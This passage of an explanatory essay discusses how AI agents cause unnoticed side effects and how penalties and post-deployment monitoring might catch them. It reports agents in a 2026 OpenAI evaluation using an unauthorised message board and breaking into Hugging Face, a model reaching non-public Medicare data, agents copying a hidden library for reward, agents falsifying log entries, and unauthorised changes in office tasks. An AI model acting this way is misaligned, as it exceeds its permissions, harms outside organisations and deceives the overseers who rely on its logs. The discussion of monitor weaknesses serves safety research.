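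Overman and Bayati prove that the method still works when judgements arrive late, but it works more slowly. With ten bearing orders a week and a twenty-week delay, the owner is always waiting for the results of 200 orders. After 1,000 orders, or about two years, this delay alone could still raise the guaranteed limit on the rate of harm by as much as 20 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes a harmless default action, and Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

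### Small impacts that add up

Impact penalties compare what happens when one agent acts with what would have happened if that agent had not acted and everyone else had carried on. This comparison can hide harm that many agents cause together.

The two hundred firms together order 60,000 bearings a month from a factory that can make 50,000. If one assistant ordered nothing, the other 199 would still order 59,700, and the shortage would remain. Every assistant's baseline therefore includes the shortage, so none of them receives much of a penalty for it.

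A developer could use as the baseline a month in which none of the assistants ordered anything. The comparison would show the shortage, but each assistant would get the blame for all of it. Dividing the blame fairly is the problem of credit assignment among agents. The developer would also need to know what the other firms' assistants were doing.

As tested, relative reachability and AUP also measure only what the agent itself can still achieve, so they may miss the harm from a rush order that delays nine other firms but leaves the assistant's own options intact.

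### Preserving other people's options

To include such costs, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for leaving others in a good position to pursue their own goals. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its last reward is

$$\alpha_1\, r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward. Each function $V$ is a guess about how well others could do from that state, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects.

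Suppose the trailer firm gains 1 point by paying a supplier late, and the supplier loses 4. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and no discounting, the assistant will learn to pay on time if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.25, even though the owner is happy to pay late.

In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The second agent followed a fixed policy, and the first learned alongside it with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and a reward that counted the second agent's results as they occurred.

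| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | First agent's return | Second agent's return | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Very little consideration was enough to prevent most of the harm. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and the total doesn't change.

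An agent that considers one party can also hurt another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. Alamdari and colleagues describe other versions of the reward that count only harm, or only the effect on whoever is worst off.

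Language-model agents can harm third parties when they help one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared code repository, where a change that helped one agent could break something for an absent team. On tasks designed to include this risk, about 44 per cent of the favours agents did for one another harmed the absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. By default, the agents didn't know about this harm and their rewards didn't count it.

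Rewarding consideration is difficult because the developer has to find out what other people's goals are. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or asking many people, but they don't solve this problem. They also acknowledge that different people's gains and losses may not be on a common scale, so the developer must still decide how to weigh people's interests, as when collecting ratings from third parties. Their agent may also learn never to finish a task, because it is penalized for its effects on others only at the end.

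This version also doesn't prevent the bearing shortage, because it assumes that all the other agents follow fixed policies. Each assistant would calculate that holding back makes almost no difference to the other firms.

### What a model already understands

All these penalties require a developer to specify a default action, a set of goals or a model of other people's interests. A new employee at the trailer firm would know without any of this that the supplier's staff depend on being paid. If an AI model understood such things too, it might avoid harms that no evaluator had labelled.

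Leike and colleagues argued that machine learning can pick up concepts nobody can define. They were writing about learning what a user wants, but the argument may apply even better to language models, which are trained on many accounts of unpaid suppliers, broken promises and faulty parts before anyone rates their behaviour. If so, feedback doesn't have to cover every possible harm, as long as it shows the model which of the concepts it has already learned, such as fairness or honesty, its developers want it to follow.

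Developers can also state such concepts directly. Overman and Bayati cite Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, as evidence that written principles can partly replace human judgement, because an AI model can use them to give feedback. A principle such as "don't shift burdens onto people who haven't agreed to bear them" covers late payments, rush orders and a table booked at every restaurant in town, without separate ratings for each.

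An agent that had really learned this principle would avoid several of the problems with impact penalties. It would know that someone who asks for an omelette expects broken eggs but not a broken vase. It would recognise that leaving a bill unpaid can do harm. Before ordering three months' stock, it could consider what would happen if every other firm did the same.

General knowledge could also help answer questions that feedback leaves open. In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, the owner's comparisons couldn't show which of two purchases with identical order forms was better. A model that knows how business owners usually feel about hidden commitments could make a good guess.

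But the argument is weaker when feedback rewards the side effect, as it does here, because the owner approves of late payment. Suppose training starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she wants what is good for everyone affected, and not just what suits her. If prompt payment scores one point higher under the first aim and late payment scores one point higher under the second, her choices will fit the second 73 per cent of the time. In a simple statistical model, about ten such comparisons are enough to bring the odds down to even. Neural networks don't perform this calculation explicitly, but they too can learn from consistent feedback that a principle has exceptions.

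### Do agents respect limits that nobody states?

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task tempted the agent to make a change the user hadn't authorised. A program compared every change with a list of permitted ones, so the results didn't depend on an AI judge.

| Temptation | Example | Runs with unauthorised changes |
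|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two emails fit the user's description | 38.8% |
| Overreach | A customer's email has a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | A look-alike email resembles the one to answer | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Moving a meeting could send new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

The researchers had told the models to ask when a request was ambiguous, so the last three rows are the better test of unstated limits. In these tasks, the agents made no unauthorised change in about 92 per cent of runs, which is good evidence that current models often respect limits the user hasn't stated.

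It is weaker evidence that they generalise from principles, because the study didn't examine how the models were trained, and some developers may have rated very similar cases. The models also differed widely in ways that had little to do with ability. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the user's goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of them and DeepSeek in 23.9 per cent.

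Outside the ambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal also contained an unauthorised change, which a user who checked only the result would miss. The benchmark uses a strict definition of authorisation, however, and doesn't measure how much harm a change does. Human reviewers agreed with it on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority.

An agent can always avoid side effects by doing less. Telling the agents to confirm changes before making them reduced violations by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

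Understanding also doesn't help if the agent can't see who might be affected. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents in a simulated shop looked up a customer whose details matched two accounts. When the search showed only the wrong account, they often changed that customer's record and leaked some of the data. Showing every match reduced both problems, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name.

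### When training teaches the wrong lesson

Further training can also weaken a model's restraint. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks in which following some rules, such as checking a record before changing it, did not affect the final result. Agents rewarded only for results learned to complete the tasks but broke the rules. Agents that were also penalized for violations broke almost none and still completed the tasks. On a harder benchmark, which a small model rarely solved with either method, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth.

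This shows that a penalty can get an agent to follow a rule that the result alone doesn't reward. But the designers had to write each rule and a program to detect violations, so the experiment doesn't show how to prevent harms that nobody thought of.

Bad behaviour learned in training can also generalise. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code also began to scheme and flatter in situations unrelated to programming. The experiment didn't reward the models for finding shortcuts, so it doesn't show by itself that reward hacking has the same effect.

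The hindsight study by Liang, Hu and colleagues comes closer, because its shop chatbot learned to mislead customers when it was rewarded for their immediate approval. The chatbot also became slightly worse at recognising made-up answers in a separate test, so the dishonesty spread a little beyond the shop.

Williams and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their models encouraged harmful habits only in the few users who rewarded that encouragement. If the trailer firm's assistant is rewarded for leaving late deliveries out of its summaries, it may start to hide other things too, and the owner may notice. Or it may hide only the late deliveries and pass every other honesty test she gives it.

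## Can monitoring after deployment supply the missing feedback?

The owner of an assistant that hides late deliveries could still find out months later, when a customer complains. If she passes the complaint on, the developer can use it in training. In principle, agents could learn this way from any harm that somebody eventually discovers, including harm that nobody thought to test for.

For monitoring to supply the missing feedback, someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to something an agent did, judge how bad it was, and retrain the agent on that judgement. When the cheap bearings fail in week twenty, the workshop has to notice that repairs are becoming more common. Its records have to connect the broken bearings to an order, and the order to the purchasing assistant. The owner then has to decide whether the saving was worth it, and the developer has to change the assistant's policy.

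A harm affects training only if it gets through all four steps. Suppose the cheap bearings always fail, with the earlier values of +10 for the saving and −30 for the failure. If a share $q$ of the failures gets through, the average return that training records is

$$10 - 30q$$

so training favours the cheap bearings unless $q$ is above one third. If each step works 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, $q$ is $0.75^4$, or about 0.32, which is slightly too low.

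As with fines, larger penalties can make up for poor detection, so a developer that knew $q$ could divide each recorded penalty by it. But some failures are easier to trace than others. Suppose the developer learns of half the failures in trailers sold nearby but only a tenth of those in exported trailers. The recorded return from buying bad bearings is then −5 for local trailers and +7 for exported ones, so the assistant learns to buy good bearings for local customers and bad ones for customers abroad. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate $q$ for each kind of harm, including kinds it has never detected.

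### How long it took to find out

Several incidents in 2026 show how slow detection and attribution can be. They happened while developers were training or testing agents, not while customers were using them, but the agents reached real outside organisations.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing past training incidents. It emailed the Australian government at a publicly available address on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records or sensitive data.

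The breach might not have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), an account of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. In such a case, waiting for the third party to complain would produce no feedback. The public account doesn't explain what in the model's training led it to go beyond its task, so the case is mainly evidence about detection.

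Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, so these cases too are as much evidence about the test set-up as about what the models had learned. But at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

The best-documented incident began with an evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts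 AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score their work.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after finding login details for Hugging Face among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins during its own investigation. Attribution took only a few days, but it needed evidence from investigations at both companies, and a small supplier with an unpaid bill has no security team to provide such evidence.

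### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes several earlier signs that its staff noticed, so detection was not the only problem.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
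| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of shared software | Staff took the software offline and blocked the known routes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in internal systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered. New agents set up another board on 8 July. More sensitive alarms might have helped, but somebody also had to understand what the existing alarms meant together.

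Training continued in the meantime. When OpenAI later reviewed millions of its models' training and evaluation runs, it found that some rewards had reinforced cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. Over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, agents tried to probe systems outside the task more often. They sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

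A slow judgement can therefore let the reward system go on encouraging behaviour that someone will eventually condemn. The agents that set up the new board in July had trained during the weeks when an earlier one was active, and OpenAI thinks this kind of experience probably made the idea of setting one up more obvious to them.

It is much less clear how much these rewards contributed to the attack. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The shared software also had previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary tests afterwards, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex, its programming product, reduced the models' tendency to break into systems by more than 99 per cent.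 Better isolation might have prevented the attack without changing what the models had learned.

The outside investigation can't settle this question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of their investigation.

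On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model and others derived from it, instead of trying to correct the model. It is now extending AI monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and actions, to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. This could shorten the delay, but agents might learn to evade the monitors.

### Effects that show only in the total

A break-in is a recognisable event, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also covers impacts that are delayed and diffuse. Roughly, an impact is diffuse if it is hard to observe in any one case and most apparent across many cases.

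One example is an agent that screens CVs, interviews applicants, decides whom to hire and then analyses how well the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, the company may take years to notice, partly because the agent also evaluates its own choices. Rejected applicants see only their own rejections, and the worst effects may be apparent only to someone who compares many companies that use such agents.

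Chan and colleagues discuss three ways to make such effects easier to find. One is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's messages or transactions that shows that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. The label can link to a description of the agent's developer, user, tools and past incidents. If an assistant's payment emails carried such a label, a supplier could include it when reporting a late payment, and a regulator might discover that complaints from forty towns involved the same model.

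Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit, because it can only catch problems that someone can recognise at the time. It can also combine information from several agents. A monitor that detected two hundred assistants ordering three months' stock of bearings on the same morning could pause the orders before they caused a shortage.

Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so investigators can go back to an action once its effects appear. For delayed effects, companies have to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped running, and may have to join them to the logs of the agent that replaced it. Chan and colleagues mention a Google service that kept logs for 72 hours for customers who didn't want them. Those logs would be gone long before the bearings failed at 140 days.

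Reports from the public could reveal harms that don't appear in any log, but they are hard to interpret. In the earlier example of fragmented feedback, a new version of the assistant raised the number of disputes across two hundred firms from 400 to 600. If one dispute in ten leads to a report, reports rise from 40 to 60, which is unlikely to be chance. But reports would rise just as much if disputes stayed at 400 and news about AI agents made people 50% more likely to report them. An identifier would help, because it would let investigators compare firms that had received the new version with firms that hadn't.

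The company that could retrain the agent may also never see the evidence. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), examines how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the companies that provide a model, those that build a system with it and those that use the system. It argues that agents widen the differences in what these companies know, and that occasional checks by regulators are poorly suited to systems that act continuously. In the trailer firm's case, the model's developer might be able to retrain it, but a software company might have the logs and the supplier might have the complaint.

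Feedback is much easier to use when one organisation has all of it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and the shop lost money. Anthropic could see what had gone wrong because there was only one agent, one shop and one set of accounts. When it repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, results in its own offices improved substantially. But these corrections did not protect the agent from a different group of users. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console.

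### Who reads the logs?

Reading agents' logs can take a lot of work. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing credits. OpenAI's own review of past tests goes back to November 2025. Information Age reports that it covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day.

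Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them. The changes were always small and made one action look like another. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, investigators are safer using logs that the agent can't write to.

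AI monitors can read more than people can, but they still miss a lot. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors of programming agents on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three parts of 100 cases each. One part comes from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor sees the session up to just before the objection and has to identify the decision the agent should have left to the user.

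The monitors identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of the sessions, depending on the model, when given the original record. The range rose to 37 to 61 per cent when the researchers' software first grouped the evidence by what the agent was doing. Three of the monitors did worse on longer records, averaging 67 per cent on the shortest third of the original records and 42 per cent on the longest third.

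The benchmark's cases are probably easier than the ones that matter most here. Every session contains a decision that a user noticed and objected to, so the benchmark leaves out harm to people who never complain. It also excludes sessions where recognising the problem required information that wasn't available before the objection. This makes it a fair test of the monitors, but it leaves out delayed problems, such as a bearing that looks fine until week twenty.

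Another part of the benchmark tests whether monitors notice when a program stops doing what its documentation describes. The researchers introduced five such mismatches into each program and checked that all its existing tests still passed. The best monitors scored 0.51 out of 1 for finding the responsible code without help, and 0.61 with the grouped evidence.

People who oversee agents often take passing tests as a sign that nothing is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The paper also describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to them.

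This is understandable when most alarms are false. Suppose one order in 1,000 hides a serious problem, and a monitor flags 60 per cent of such orders and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it flags 6 harmful and about 100 harmless ones. An owner who approved every flagged order without reading it would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents also gradually lose the skills that oversight requires, because they get less practice at doing the work themselves. They warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. For instance, a developer that counts every approval as a good rating trains the agent on judgements that tired users never really made. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and making them stop and think at important moments.

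The paper reports no new experiments and relies partly on older research into other kinds of automation. It makes a good case that adding a person doesn't guarantee useful feedback, but it doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at overseeing agents or how much the remedies it proposes help.

### Harm that nobody reports or can undo

Some harms go unreported because the people affected don't know about them. If the purchasing assistant never asks a certain supplier for a quote, the supplier doesn't know that it has lost anything. The companies that hold the logs could look for such patterns, but they don't always have a reason to. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might subtly favour their own developers, as large online platforms have favoured their own products. The developer would then be a poor choice to investigate the pattern, because it profits from it.

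Outside auditors could examine random samples of an agent's actions without waiting for a complaint. Governments could also require developers to report incidents. At the Australian hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported mandatory reporting of breaches and said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Such a rule could have shortened the weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the weeks before the discovery. It would also apply only to events that a developer recognises as breaches, so a purchase order would go unreported.

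Even a complete report cannot undo harm that has already happened. If the two hundred trailer firms each place ten bearing orders a week, they will have placed 40,000 by the time the first bearings fail, twenty weeks later. Retraining the assistants would improve future orders but would not repair the trailers already built. The developer could limit the damage to 1,000 orders by releasing the new version to five firms first and waiting twenty weeks, but this would delay any improvements for the other firms.

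More complete logs also mean less privacy. Complete logs from an assistant that handles a firm's email would include the firm's prices, its disputes and the personal details of people who never agreed to use an AI agent. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents do much of people's work for them, monitoring the agents amounts to monitoring the people, and governments or companies could abuse this. The conflict between monitoring and privacy is especially sharp for delayed effects, because the logs must be kept for years before anyone knows which of them will matter.

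Companies can reduce the intrusion by limiting who may read the logs and in how much detail. A regulator looking for an increase in disputes needs only totals, and could ask for individual records only when it has a specific reason. Companies could also keep records of orders and payments for years and delete everything else after a few weeks. But they would then have to decide early what to keep, and they might delete the email in which the assistant promised two years of purchases.
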